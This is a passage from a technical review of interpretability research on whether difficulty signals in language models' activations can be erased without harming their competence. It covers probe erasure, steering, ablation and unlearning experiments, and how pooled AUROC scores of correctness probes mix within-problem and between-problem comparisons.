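Some support comes from *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, in which Anders Gjølbye, Lars Kai Hansen and Sanmi Koyejo compare six models trained for reasoning with ordinary instruction-tuned models of the same size and family. One task was Boolean satisfiability, which means deciding whether any assignment of true and false meets a list of logical conditions. Every reasoning model was better at this than its counterpart, yet probes predicted difficulty less accurately from its representations while it wrote. On held-out problems, the probes' R-squared, the share of the variation in difficulty that they predict, was 0.16 to 0.33 for the reasoning models and 0.36 to 0.50 for the others. So a model can be more competent than another even though difficulty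 is less readable in its representations. Lugoloobi and Russell found the reverse relationship for human difficulty during their training run.

The comparison has a flaw, though. Before fitting these probes, Gjølbye and colleagues subtracted from both the activations and the difficulty labels whatever solution length could predict. A reasoning model that writes much more on hard puzzles may lose more of its difficulty signal in this step, in which case the signal only looks fainter.

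### The shape of a reasoning path

The same paper has the most direct evidence on whether a model uses its difficulty signal. Gjølbye and colleagues recorded the residual stream at every tenth token while a model wrote its solution. The recordings for each solution form a path through activation space. The path's directness is the straight-line distance from start to end divided by the path's total length, so a straight path has a directness of 1.

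Longer paths are less direct even when the steps are random. A random walk of T equal steps typically ends about √T steps from its start, so its directness is about 1/√T, which is 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 400. Models write more on hard problems, so raw directness falls with difficulty even if nothing else about the reasoning changes. To correct for this, the researchers regressed directness on the logarithm of the solution's length and computed the rank correlation between the residual and difficulty, which they call the coupling. The difficulty values come from a Rasch model fitted to the results of 32 language models.

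On 500 programming problems from Codeforces, the correction changed the median correlation for the reasoning models from −0.73 to +0.41, while their counterparts ended near zero. So for a given length, reasoning models take straighter paths on harder programming problems. In mathematics, the corrected median was only +0.05.

The coupling depends somewhat on how length is corrected for. Replacing the logarithm with 1/√length gave nearly the same results (a rank correlation of 0.96 with the original). But regressing the logarithm of directness gave results unrelated to the original ones (−0.003), and comparing solutions within bands of similar length gave partly opposite ones (−0.62). The gap between reasoning models and their counterparts appeared under all four corrections, though its size varied.

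### Four tests on one model

If a model uses its own difficulty signal to adapt its reasoning, that signal should contribute to the coupling between difficulty and reasoning. Gjølbye and colleagues tested this on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning generated by DeepSeek's R1.

The first test was a simple projection that deleted the direction of the best difficulty probe from the recorded paths. At the middle layer on code, the coupling was 0.4829 both before and after the deletion. Deleting any of 100 random directions had about the same effect.

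They also ran INLP to remove the difficulty information that linear probes can still read after a single projection. Three rounds on code lowered the probe's R-squared from 0.215 to 0.012, and six rounds on mathematics lowered it from 0.295 to 0.017. The coupling went from 0.4829 to 0.4828 on code and from 0.1734 to 0.1737 on mathematics. This is the strongest of the four results, because the coupling barely changed even when almost no difficulty information was left for linear probes to read.

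Their mediation analysis involves no edit. It measures how much of the link between difficulty and directness is mediated by the difficulty estimate that a probe reads at the end of the prompt. This is calculated as the variation explained by that estimate divided by the variation explained by the true difficulty. On code the ratio was 0.171, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 3.159, which is compatible with the estimate explaining almost nothing or more than the true difficulty does. On mathematics the interval reached 371. The analysis therefore adds little evidence either way.

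Finally, they steered the model while it reasoned about Codeforces problems. At each step they added the probe direction multiplied by α, scaled so that α = 1 is one standard deviation of the data along that direction. They repeated this with a random direction and with one perpendicular to the probe direction.

| Direction added | Coupling with no push (α = 0) | Coupling over eight pushes (α from −3 to +3) | Mean length with no push, in tokens | Mean length over eight pushes, in tokens |
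|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty probe | 0.526 | 0.355 to 0.471 | 39,279 | 38,338 to 40,386 |
| Random | 0.372 | 0.256 to 0.434 | 40,531 | 39,596 to 40,906 |
| Perpendicular to the probe | 0.324 | 0.320 to 0.490 | 38,894 | 38,197 to 41,226 |

Length stayed within 5% throughout, no direction produced a steady trend, and Gjølbye and colleagues could not distinguish the probe direction from the other two. They conclude that the four tests together are inconsistent with the linearly readable difficulty direction playing a causal role, and that reasoning training produces the difficulty signal and the adaptation of the path independently. If they are right, this would strongly support the case that difficulty can be removed without loss.

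The three steering runs at α = 0 all use the unedited model, so they should differ only by chance, but their coupling ranges from 0.324 to 0.526. The steering test therefore couldn't distinguish a real effect of 0.1 from noise. The lengths vary less, by about 4% between the unedited runs, so a large effect on length looks unlikely. However, the average lengths exceed the limit of 32,768 tokens that the paper gives for all models. If the steering runs had a higher limit and many solutions reached it, length would stay constant whatever effect steering had.

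The direction is also less likely to affect length because they found it in data from which they had already removed everything that length predicts. It therefore represents the part of difficulty least related to how much the model writes. These results are compatible with the fact that gpt-oss-20b writes more on problems people find hard, since the relevant signal may be in the part they removed.

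### Editing a recording

More importantly, the erasure results don't show that difficulty can be removed without harming competence. Gjølbye and colleagues deleted difficulty from saved activations after the model had finished writing, so the deletion couldn't affect its answers. Even if the model relied completely on its difficulty direction and would fail every problem without it, the projection and INLP tests could have produced the same results.

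These tests show only that the difficulty direction doesn't contain the part of the path that makes hard problems look straighter. They measure the shape of a path, and according to the paper, its corrected statistics don't directly measure the quality of reasoning. The intervention experiment that measured accuracy used other directions, for behaviors such as changing strategy, which the researchers had carried over from another model. Most of those directions failed to track the behavior in the new model, so their lack of effect on accuracy is unsurprising.

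Even as a test of shape, the erasure had little chance of finding anything. The paper doesn't discuss this, but it follows from how directness is computed. An activation in this model has 3,584 entries, and a squared distance is the sum of the squared differences along 3,584 perpendicular directions. If movement is spread evenly over them, deleting three directions removes 3/3,584 of every squared distance, or 0.08%, and shortens every distance by 0.04%. Directness is a ratio of two distances that shrink by nearly the same factor, so it changes even less, and the ranking of 500 problems by directness stays almost fixed. Even a direction with 100 times the average movement would account for 2.7% of the squared distances. The test could have detected a difficulty direction that accounted for most of the movement, but it had almost no power to detect one with an ordinary share, even if later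 layers read it. Erasing random directions also changed almost nothing, which fits this explanation.

The actual share may be well below average. The researchers undid a rescaling of the coordinates to obtain the direction, and Jiang warned that this step can tilt a direction towards coordinates that barely vary. Such a tilt would also weaken the steering test, because the size of each push was set by how much the data vary along the direction. If they vary little, even a push of three standard deviations is small.

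After INLP erasure, the coupling on code was still 0.48, so the edited recordings still carry information about difficulty in how direct the reasoning path is relative to its length. No linear probe on individual activations would find this information. Erasing the linear signal therefore did not stop difficulty from contaminating other measurements that use whole reasoning paths.

### Changing a model's expected success

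Direct evidence on accuracy comes from work on a related property, the model's own chance of success. In *Confidence is Not Competence*, Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) trained a probe at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model would solve the problem. They used 423 solved and 423 unsolved problems with the same mix of topics and matching lengths, so the probe could not rely on topic or length. Its accuracy peaked at about 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. They use the term "solvability belief" for what the probe reads. Because the labels are the model's own successes and failures, this property is close to difficulty for that model rather than for people.

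Sanyal and colleagues then steered at that one token, at the layer where the probe worked best. On hard mathematics problems that the model had failed, adding the direction raised the probe's predicted chance of success from 0.04 to 0.97, but accuracy stayed at 8.4%. In the same test on logic puzzles, programming and planning, accuracy moved by at most 0.2 percentage points. The reverse experiment matters more for the question of harm. On mathematics problems that the model could solve, they pushed the prediction down from 0.94 to 0.05, and accuracy went from 91.3% to 91.2%.

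If this signal controlled how much effort the model invests, or whether it gives up, we would expect such a large change to reduce accuracy somewhat. These experiments are therefore better evidence for harmless removal than the recorded paths, but they have two weaknesses. First, the probe reads the activation along the same direction that the researchers add, so a large enough push must flip its prediction, whether or not any later layer responds. Second, the edit changes only one token. The model could rebuild its estimate from the rest of the prompt, which the solution tokens can still draw on. The signal is weaker there but still present, since the same kind of probe already reaches 65% halfway through the prompt.

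Like any steering, the push also left the differences in expected success between problems in place.

As an explanation for the null result, Sanyal and colleagues propose that assessing a problem and solving it happen in spaces of different complexity. They measure complexity by the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the variances of the activations along their principal components. If the variance is spread equally over k components, PR is k, and if one component has all of it, PR is 1. At the end of the prompt they found 33.6 for problems with a positive prediction and 44.4 for those with a negative one. During the written solution they found 16.0 for successful attempts and 17.9 for failed ones. They argue that a small linear push in the more complex space can't redirect the simpler process that follows.

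The numbers don't support so strong a conclusion. The paper calls the difference an order of magnitude, but the ratios are between 1.9 and 2.8. More importantly, a process can follow a simple path and still depend on its starting conditions. A ball rolling down a channel moves in one dimension, but a nudge at the top can decide which channel it enters. The participation ratio measures how activations are spread out at each stage, but it doesn't show which of them affect the next stage.

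### Pushing towards correctness

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) tried a wider range of interventions on a much smaller model. They trained a transformer with 3 million parameters on an arithmetic game in which the player combines six numbers to reach a target and can go back after a dead end. At every step, one can check whether the target is still within reach. Linear probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUROC rising to about 0.94 by the end of the solution. The probes track correctness along the way, which can change within one attempt, unlike the problem's difficulty.

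The researchers added directions from three sources: the probes, the difference between the average activations of correct and incorrect attempts, and a vector optimized to make correct final answers more likely. None improved accuracy reliably. In one set of comparisons on 256 problems, the most successful settings corrected five answers each, but the averaged direction made four other answers wrong and the optimized vector made three wrong. Steering with the probe directions at all 22 attention heads corrected three answers and made seven wrong.

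The vector optimized to produce correct answers also failed, which suggests that adding a fixed vector in any direction is a poor way to improve this model's reasoning. The failure of the probe directions is therefore only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the correctness signal. Nwadike and colleagues also report that steering changed the length of solutions and how often the model backtracked, and that steering at more points in the solution mainly broke more answers.

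A model may need a direction even if pushing along it doesn't improve the model's performance. For example, a model that multiplies two numbers needs its intermediate results, but we wouldn't expect it to multiply better if they were all raised by the same amount. Nwadike and colleagues steered the model but did not ablate the direction, so their experiments don't show whether deleting it would do harm.

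### Deleting directions in running models

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, did test how deleting a property from a model's activations affects its answers, though the property was again correctness. They were studying whether different language models represent and solve problems alike, using 800 questions on mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. They trained probes to predict whether a model's answer would be correct, projected the probe's subspace out of the activations at the layer where the probe predicted best, and counted how many answers changed.

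Only 1.5% of answers changed, and Usama and Chang call the correctness information epiphenomenal, meaning that it is present but has almost no influence on the answer. The 1.5% comes from five questions, the only ones that all 14 models in the main group had answered correctly. If all 14 models were tested, they gave 70 answers, of which about one changed. Usama and Chang also ran a larger test, giving eight models 60 to 100 questions each from those that at least ten of the 14 models could solve. On average, 5.5% of answers changed, with individual models between 3% and 7%.

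The model had originally answered every question in the larger test correctly, so a changed answer is normally a wrong one. A loss of 5.5% on fairly easy questions is small but not zero. The study can't show what caused the loss, because its report doesn't compare the edit with removing random subspaces of the same size. The edit may also have removed little information about correctness. A probe trained on one model and applied to another was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. A probe for a yes-or-no label normally has only one vector of weights, so the "subspace" may have been close to a single direction, with correctness still readable from other directions.

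The most encouraging result for clean removal is about a property less closely related to difficulty. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) studies how a language model's earlier answers influence its later ones, and finds a direction in the model's representations that carries this influence. Deleting the direction at every token, across a band of layers, left at most 14% of the influence in each of the 19 instruction-tuned models tested. The researchers made the edit while the models were running, changed the behavior they targeted, and also measured general ability.

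The side effects depended heavily on whether they edited the first token. When they did, perplexity rose by 9% or less in 14 models, but it rose by 81% in Qwen3-32B and grew to 15.4 times its former value in Gemma-2-27B, where accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 23 percentage points. When they left the first token alone, the edit still removed the influence of earlier answers, but perplexity rose by at most 1.3% in 18 of the 19 models and by 10% in Gemma-2-27B. MMLU accuracy changed by between −3.5 and +1.3 points.

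Most of the damage the original version did to Gemma-2-27B came from editing one token that the targeted behavior didn't need. Someone who had run only that version could have wrongly concluded that the property was inseparable from the model's competence. A badly designed ablation of difficulty could mislead in the same way, so a drop in accuracy alone doesn't show that difficulty can't be removed without loss.

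Even with the better edit, only 16 of the 19 models kept at least 90% of their answers to questions asked in isolation, and *Written Once, Read Differently* attributes part of the direction to a general tendency to answer yes or no. Difficulty is likely to be harder to remove without loss because it is defined by who can solve a problem, while a model's tendency to stick to its earlier answers need not be related to whether it can solve one.

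## The case that removing difficulty removes competence

The things that make a problem hard are usually things its solver has to deal with. A ten-step proof is harder than a three-step one, and a model writing the longer proof has to keep track of more intermediate results. If a model's activations represent difficulty by combining quantities like these, erasing difficulty also erases part of each quantity, and the model should get worse at solving problems. No paper makes this whole argument, but the loss in each quantity is easy to calculate from its correlation with difficulty, and several groups have intervened on difficulty or closely related properties.

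### What the solver needs

Some features that make a problem hard may also be ones a model needs to solve it. The number of steps is the simplest candidate, and depth of nesting is another. Deeper nesting makes an expression harder, but a model also needs to represent the nesting to get the order of operations right. To evaluate 2 × (3 + 4 × (5 − 1)), for example, it has to work out the inner bracket first. A third candidate is the method a problem calls for. Problems that need generating functions are harder on average than problems that need long division, and a model can hardly apply a method it doesn't represent in some form.

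Difficulty probes can draw on properties such as plan length. In the planning study by Huang and colleagues, removing plan length and similar properties weakened the larger model's probe a lot but the smaller model's only a little.

### The cost of correlation

Let q be a quantity the model needs, such as the number of steps, and let D be difficulty. Rescale both to mean 0 and variance 1, and call their correlation r. Then

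q = rD + e,

where e is the part of q that difficulty can't predict linearly. It is uncorrelated with D and has variance 1 − r².

Now erase D, with LEACE or any other method that leaves no linear trace of it. Let y be any weighted sum of the edited activations, rescaled to variance 1. Because y is uncorrelated with D,

cov(y, q) = r · cov(y, D) + cov(y, e) = cov(y, e).

A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, which here is √(1 − r²). The share of q's variance that y explains is the square of this covariance, so it is at most 1 − r², or 64% at r = 0.6 and 19% at r = 0.9. The two-coordinate example reached this limit, and training a new readout on the edited activations can't raise the limit. The network's own weights may do worse, since training fitted them to unedited activations.

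The best possible readout is missing the term rD, so its error grows with the distance from average difficulty. Suppose the problems in a dataset take 6 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and r = 0.6. For a problem two standard deviations harder than average, the readout is 0.6 × 2 × 2 = 2.4 steps too low. It is 2.4 steps too high for a problem equally far below average, and has no error for a problem of average difficulty. An experiment that reports only overall accuracy could therefore miss damage on the hardest problems, especially if the dataset contains few of them.

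The loss can also be larger than r². Suppose the best linear probe for difficulty has a correlation of ρ with the label. To erase the label, a linear edit has to delete the probe's whole estimate. The part of the label that the probe misses is uncorrelated with anything linearly readable from the activations. If q was linearly readable before the edit, its correlation with the probe's estimate is therefore r/ρ, which is higher than r, so the edit leaves at most 1 − r²/ρ² of q's variance. With r = 0.6 and ρ = 0.85, roughly the value of ρ for human difficulty on AMC problems, that is 50% instead of 64%. With the same correction, erasing human difficulty would leave about 40% of the variance in gpt-oss-20b's estimate of its own success at the low reasoning setting and 71% at the high one, instead of 58% and 80%.

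How much this matters depends on how many quantities make up difficulty. If difficulty is a sum of uncorrelated quantities, the squares of their correlations with it add up to 1. Removing difficulty therefore removes half the variance of each quantity if there are two equal ones, but a negligible share if there are many. The argument for harm holds only if a few quantities account for most of difficulty, or if some layer reads a combination of them that is close to difficulty itself. Nobody has measured whether either condition holds for the competition problems that most difficulty probes use.

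### The cost of overlap

There is a similar formula for directions. Let k be the unit direction that carries q, let d be the unit difficulty direction, and let c = k · d be the cosine of the angle between them. Projecting out d turns k into k − cd, and

|k − cd|² = 1 − 2c² + c² = 1 − c².

The projection therefore removes a fraction c² of k's squared length, which is 36% at the cosine of 0.6 from the earlier example. If the edit deletes a whole subspace, as INLP does, c² becomes the squared length of the part of k that lies in that subspace, and it can only grow with each round.

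If the two directions overlapped only by chance, this loss would be tiny. For two random directions in 3,584 dimensions, the average value of c² is 1/3,584, or about 0.03%. A cosine of 0.6 would need another explanation, such as a probe that gets much of its accuracy from q.

LEACE avoids this loss. Even after a crude projection, a later layer could compensate by scaling up what remains, unless c is exactly 1. However, rescaling cannot recover the r² lost to correlation.

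### Ways around the loss

The limit of 1 − r² applies to linear readouts, but a transformer also computes nonlinear functions of its activations. Suppose one entry is 1 for problems that need induction and 0 for the rest, with equal numbers of both, and its correlation with difficulty is 0.3. If difficulty is fully readable, LEACE subtracts 0.15D from this entry, up to a constant. For problems within two standard deviations of average difficulty, the entry moves by at most 0.3. It is then between 0.7 and 1.3 for problems that need induction and between −0.3 and 0.3 for the others. A layer that applies a threshold at 0.5 can therefore still separate these problems perfectly, even though a linear readout has lost 9% of the variance.

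Erasure also preserves differences between equally hard problems. If two problems have the same D, rD is the same for both, and the difference in e equals the difference in q. So after erasure a model could still distinguish a long but routine calculation from a short proof that requires an unusual idea.

A model may also not need q in linear form, or at all. It can solve a ten-step problem by working out each step from the text so far, without representing the number ten. And if an edit touches only one layer or a few tokens, later layers can recompute q from the rest of the prompt. The algebra therefore limits what one can read linearly at the edited place, but an experiment is needed to measure how much accuracy the model loses.

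### Pushing a model towards "easy"

Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B along a difficulty direction, given by the weights of its AMC probe, while it worked on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. They measured accuracy and sorted the results by predicted difficulty. Steering towards "easy" raised accuracy at every difficulty level, most at the strongest setting, −3. Steering towards "hard" lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems, except that a setting of +1 raised accuracy on the hard ones.

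The output clearly depends on something along this direction. But a push that makes hard problems look easy led to shorter answers, and more of them were right. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the model uses its difficulty estimate to decide how much work to do, because the push should then have led to too little work and more mistakes.

The likely reason is that the unsteered model often failed for reasons that had little to do with effort. In Lugoloobi and Russell's printed example, the model repeated a single word until it reached the length limit, both unsteered and at +3. At −3 it wrote Python-style code and gave the correct answer, 64. They report that steering to −3 shortened the text and added code on most questions, and that reinforcement learning also made the model write more code. So steering may have helped by breaking loops or by switching the model to code, and other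 directions might do that equally well. Their paper reports no test with random directions. The steering test in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* did include random directions, but it measured length and path shape, not accuracy.

Lugoloobi and Russell caution that the effect may be specific to this one small model.

### Signals that set how long a model reasons

Difficulty is more directly connected to competence through the length of the model's reasoning. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies vectors in the activations that set the number of reasoning tokens in advance. The more strongly the model was steered against such a vector, the fewer reasoning tokens it used and the worse it performed. Steering in the other direction could improve performance. The vector controlled the length of the reasoning but not the length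 of the final answer.

Planned length is a natural candidate for q. If it has a correlation of 0.6 with difficulty, then after difficulty is erased, a linear readout can recover at most 64% of the variance in planned length. The lost variance is the part that gives hard problems longer reasoning, so the model would plan too little reasoning for hard problems and too much for easy ones. Steering shows that cutting the planned length can reduce accuracy, but it doesn't reproduce this pattern because it shortens the reasoning on all problems.

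The attention-head experiment by Lee and colleagues makes it less certain that the difficulty signal itself sets answer length. Making problems look harder had shortened the answers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In a later test, making problems look easier also shortened them, by 108 tokens on average. These answers were 90 tokens shorter than after the same kind of edit to random heads, so these particular heads do affect length. But if the heads passed on a difficulty estimate that something else turned into a length, we would expect opposite edits to have opposite effects.

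In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied a related signal, a model's confidence in an answer it has just proposed. They used three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. Such models tend to keep checking an answer they already have. In 84% to 89% of solutions only one answer appeared, yet the models proposed it about five to nine times on average. After a proposal, the researchers added the start of a sentence prompting the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They then subtracted the average activation for low ratings from the average for high ratings to get a confidence direction.

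Adding a tenth of this direction from the start of the reasoning shortened the output by 8% to 20%, depending on the model. On AIME 2026, a competition mathematics test, Olmo 3 32B's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. That is a difference of 6 in 120 attempts and could be chance, since the 95% interval runs from a loss of 13.3 points to a gain of 2.5. The average over five benchmarks is better evidence. On that average, Olmo lost 2.3 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 4.3, while the other two models lost 0.4 and 1.2 points, with intervals that include zero.

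When Cheng and colleagues let Olmo write 5,000 tokens before steering it, its AIME accuracy was 79.2%. They suspect that early steering makes the model overconfident at pivotal steps, where backtracking would have helped.

Another of their tests shows that confidence can both help and harm. They steered Olmo from the moment it proposed an answer. When the proposal was wrong but the model had solved the problem in at least one attempt, it went on to reach the right answer in 16% of continuations without steering and 11% with a strong push towards confidence. When the proposal was right but the model had failed the problem in another attempt, it ended with a wrong answer in 7% of continuations without steering and 4% with the push. So added confidence makes the model more likely to keep its answer, right or wrong. This does the most harm where early answers are often wrong, presumably on hard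 problems.

These results support functional entanglement better than the difficulty-steering experiment does, because they show a plausible mechanism. Sanyal and colleagues, by contrast, found that a large change in a model's expected success did not change its accuracy. Their intervention affected one token of the prompt, while Cheng and colleagues kept steering as the model wrote, which leaves less opportunity to recompute the original signal. However, confidence in a proposed answer differs from difficulty because it can change over the course of a solution while the problem's difficulty stays fixed. The part of the confidence signal that changes could survive the erasure of difficulty.

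### Deleting a problem's hierarchy

*H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) deleted a problem's hierarchical structure from a model's representations, whereas steering experiments don't delete anything. Hierarchical structure is the kind of quantity the argument is about. In the main task, the model had to write out the shortest path from one node to another in a small binary tree with shuffled labels. One probe predicted a node's depth in the tree. Another was fitted to find a subspace of up to five dimensions in which the distance between two activations matches the number of edges between the two nodes.

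They then projected out the combined six-dimensional subspace at one layer for every token the model processed. On tree problems the model had originally solved, accuracy fell sharply, about as much as when they deleted the six directions along which activations vary most during the reasoning. This comparison matters because they had looked for the hierarchy subspace within the ten directions of largest variance, which hold about 90% of the total in most layers, and deleting a large part of the variance can harm performance whatever it encodes.

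Dawes and colleagues also tried GSM8K. Its problems have no explicit tree, so the researchers used a language model to label which earlier steps each solution step depends on, and fitted new probes to the resulting graphs. They tested a reasoning model and an older chat model, both with 14 billion parameters, and counted how many correct answers became wrong.

| Deleted subspace | Correct answers lost, reasoning model | Correct answers lost, chat model |
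|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.75% | 6.23% |
| Depth | 3.02% | 18.36% |
| Distance | 5.49% | 33.77% |
| Depth and distance | 4.40% | 39.02% |

The chat model evidently depends on something in these subspaces, but the evidence for the reasoning model is weak. The reasoning model lost 20 of 364 answers when the distance subspace was deleted and 10 when a random one was. Deleting the depth subspace, the closest match to depth of nesting, lost one more answer than the random deletion, and deleting both distance and depth lost fewer answers than deleting distance alone.

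Counting only originally correct answers also makes any edit look worse than it is, because some wrong answers become right. This happened when the reasoning model had to find common ancestors in trees, a task from HiBench, a benchmark of hierarchical tasks. The model solved 33 of 82 questions before the edit. After Dawes and colleagues deleted the hierarchy subspace, it solved 17 of those 33 and 16 that it had previously got wrong, so the total was still 33. When they deleted a random subspace instead, it kept 24 and gained 11, for a total of 35. The hierarchy edit changed many more answers than the random one but left the model about as competent as before. For GSM8K, Dawes and colleagues report only the losses, so the net loss there is probably smaller than the one in the table.

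These results apply to difficulty only to the extent that difficulty correlates with hierarchy. Erasing difficulty removes only part of the hierarchical information, in proportion to the square of that correlation (r²) if difficulty is fully readable. In the reasoning model, deleting the whole distance subspace reduced performance by under three percentage points more than a random deletion did. Erasing difficulty would probably do less damage than that through the loss of hierarchical information, although it could do further damage by removing other information. The effect could be much larger in the chat model.

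### Varying the entanglement

None of these experiments varied the model's entanglement, so they can't show that entanglement causes the damage. Work on unlearning comes closest to doing this. Unlearning tries to remove a trained model's knowledge of one domain while keeping the rest, and damage to the rest corresponds to the loss of competence.

*What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) reported that every unlearning algorithm it tested worked less well when the examples to forget and the examples to keep were more entangled in the model's representations. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) found a similar pattern in text-to-image models. When such a model unlearned "horse", its pictures of donkeys and zebras also got worse. For one unlearning method, the score for concepts that should survive fell steadily as estimated entanglement rose, from 31.96 for castles (entanglement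 0.27) to 1.81 for dogs (0.89). But donkeys and castles differ in many ways besides entanglement, and so do sets of examples chosen for their entanglement.

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, kept the data and the unlearning methods fixed and varied the model. They trained six language models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, in which biology articles make up about 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they reserved the parameters of 64 of the 4,096 hidden units and one of the 32 attention heads for biology. During one phase of training, biology articles updated only these parameters. For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the biology parameters off so that the model learned to work without them. This phase took up 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps, depending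 on the model.

Wybitul and colleagues confirmed with three measures that a longer special phase moves the final-layer representations of biology articles farther from those of other articles. The largest change came between 40% and 60%. They then unlearned biology with three standard methods and compared how much each model's prediction error on unrelated articles had risen by the time its error on biology had risen by 0.4.

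With two of the methods, this side effect was about four times smaller in the most disentangled models than in the model with ordinary training. One trains the model to predict biology text badly while continuing to train it on other text. The other pushes the activations for biology text towards random directions and holds the activations for other text in place. With the third method, the side effect was only 1.3 times smaller, a difference within the margin of error. This method moves all the weights away from their starting values while training on other text and never uses biology articles, which may be why separating biology made little difference.

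The experiment is the best evidence that entanglement in the model increases the side effects of removal, but Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may change properties other than entanglement. An obvious one is where knowledge is stored. The special phase concentrates biology in a small set of parameters, and that alone may make it easier to remove. The size of the damage also matters as much as the ratio. The method that edits activations, and so most resembles an ablation, had very small side effects even in the most entangled model, about a hundredth of those of the weakest method.

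Difficulty would also be harder to separate in this way than biology. The training relies on having articles both about biology and about other topics, but every problem has a difficulty, so there is no set of problems from which a model could learn difficulty alone. Competence may be more like medicine, chemistry and earth science, which share content with biology. Wybitul and colleagues found that unlearning biology hurt performance on these topics more than on unrelated ones. Disentangled models still did better with two of the unlearning methods, but the results for the activation-editing method were unclear.

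Even a training method that gave difficulty its own perpendicular direction would remove only the harm from overlap, c². The harm from correlation, r², would remain, because the set of problems determines how strongly difficulty correlates with the number of steps.

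## The case for controlling difficulty in the data rather than in the model

Researchers can also control for difficulty in the data. To test whether a correctness probe detects anything besides difficulty, they can check whether it scores a right and a wrong answer to the same problem differently. This can't harm the model's competence, because it doesn't change the model. Bulut makes the most detailed case for such controls, but doesn't compare them with erasure.

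### What a pooled score contains

Researchers usually test correctness probes on attempts at many different problems and report the AUROC. To compute it, they form every possible pair of one correct and one wrong attempt and count the share of pairs in which the correct attempt has the higher score. A tie counts as half. Bulut separates the pairs that come from the same problem from those that come from different problems:

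pooled AUROC = λ · (within-problem AUROC) + (1 − λ) · (between-problem AUROC),

where λ is the share of pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem.

Suppose a model attempts an easy problem and a hard problem ten times each, and gets nine right on the easy one and one right on the hard one. That makes ten correct and ten wrong attempts, which form 100 pairs of one correct and one wrong attempt. Now score every attempt at the easy problem 1 and every attempt at the hard problem 0.

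| Correct attempt | Wrong attempt | Number of pairs | Result | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | Easy problem | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| Hard problem | Hard problem | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| Easy problem | Hard problem | 9 × 9 = 81 | Right order | 81 |
| Hard problem | Easy problem | 1 × 1 = 1 | Wrong order | 0 |

The 18 pairs within a problem give an AUROC of 0.5, the 82 pairs across problems give 81/82, and the pooled AUROC is 0.90. The probe's score contains no information about how any attempt is going, even though most people would call a probe with that pooled AUROC good.

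With only two problems, a score that also ranked the attempts at each problem perfectly would reach 0.99, clearly above the 0.90 for a score based on the problem alone. With 50 easy and 50 hard problems, the score based on the problem alone still gets 0.90, but only 900 of the 250,000 pairs compare attempts at the same problem. Raising the within-problem AUROC from 0.5 to 1, with the other pairs unchanged, would add less than 0.002. If there is only one attempt per problem, λ is zero and the pooled AUROC doesn't measure within-problem ranking.

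Pooling over solvers causes a similar problem in evaluating predictors of difficulty. One test subtracts the predicted difficulty from each solver's ability and checks whether the result ranks successes above failures. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) shows that assigning the same difficulty to every task still gives an AUROC of 0.715 on this test, because stronger solvers succeed more often.

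### How far difficulty alone can go

Bulut measured how well difficulty alone predicts whether an attempt at a problem succeeds, using 192,315 attempts by DeepSeek-R1 at 91,573 problems. He scored each attempt by the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem. For 92% of the problems there was only one other attempt, so the score was whether that attempt had succeeded. The score did not use the text of the question or the attempt, and it reached an AUROC of 0.873. On 64 science questions from GPQA-diamond, with 256 attempts at each by Llama-3.3-70B, it reached 0.917.

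This score is even at a disadvantage, because it ranks every correct attempt below the wrong attempts at the same problem. In the example, a correct attempt at the easy problem gets 8/9, because eight of the nine other attempts are correct, while the wrong attempt gets 9/9. This lowers the pooled AUROC from 0.90 to 0.81.

Bulut points out that 0.873 falls within the 0.79 to 0.95 range that papers report for probes on internal states. The comparison is only suggestive, because those papers used other datasets, and the AUROC that difficulty can reach depends on how much a dataset's problems vary.

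Bulut's reconstruction of a published probe is more direct evidence. He used public solutions by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to 128 problems from the MATH dataset, with 256 attempts per problem, and ran the text through the model again to recover its activations. The pooled AUROC after four tokens was 0.849, close to the 0.84 Joey David reported in 2025 with one attempt per problem. The within-problem AUROC averaged 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527) over the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong attempts. That average stayed near chance at all ten points Bulut tested, up to 512 tokens.

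Bulut computed the pooled figure on eight attempts at each of the 128 problems, but the within-problem figure on all 256 attempts at the 22. The difference probably matters little, since those 22 problems account for 94% of all the failures.

The pooled AUROC fell to 0.586 by token 16 and to about 0.55 from token 32 onward. Bulut attributes this to traces of the prompt that the last tokens carry at first and lose as the model writes. The probe was also not a particularly good measure of difficulty. On the same attempts, the success rate of each problem's other 255 attempts had an AUROC of 0.981.

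A probe trained on attempts at many problems might miss a signal within individual problems, so Bulut also subtracted each problem's average activation and trained a new probe on what was left. It was at chance after four tokens and never exceeded an AUROC of 0.556. Probes trained separately on each problem did no better on average, but after four tokens they reached 0.78 to 0.92 on three of the 22 problems. In two of those three, the wrong attempts were four to six times shorter than the right ones, which suggests that the model sometimes answered without reasoning. The third problem's AUROC of 0.78 is weaker evidence, because the best of the 22 problems reached up to 0.76 with randomly shuffled labels.

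So some information about the attempt exists early on, but the published kind of probe doesn't detect it. Bulut limits his conclusions to early signals in the models he tested. He expects that the result may differ in larger models, in other subjects, or just after a model states an intermediate answer.

### Comparing attempts at the same problem

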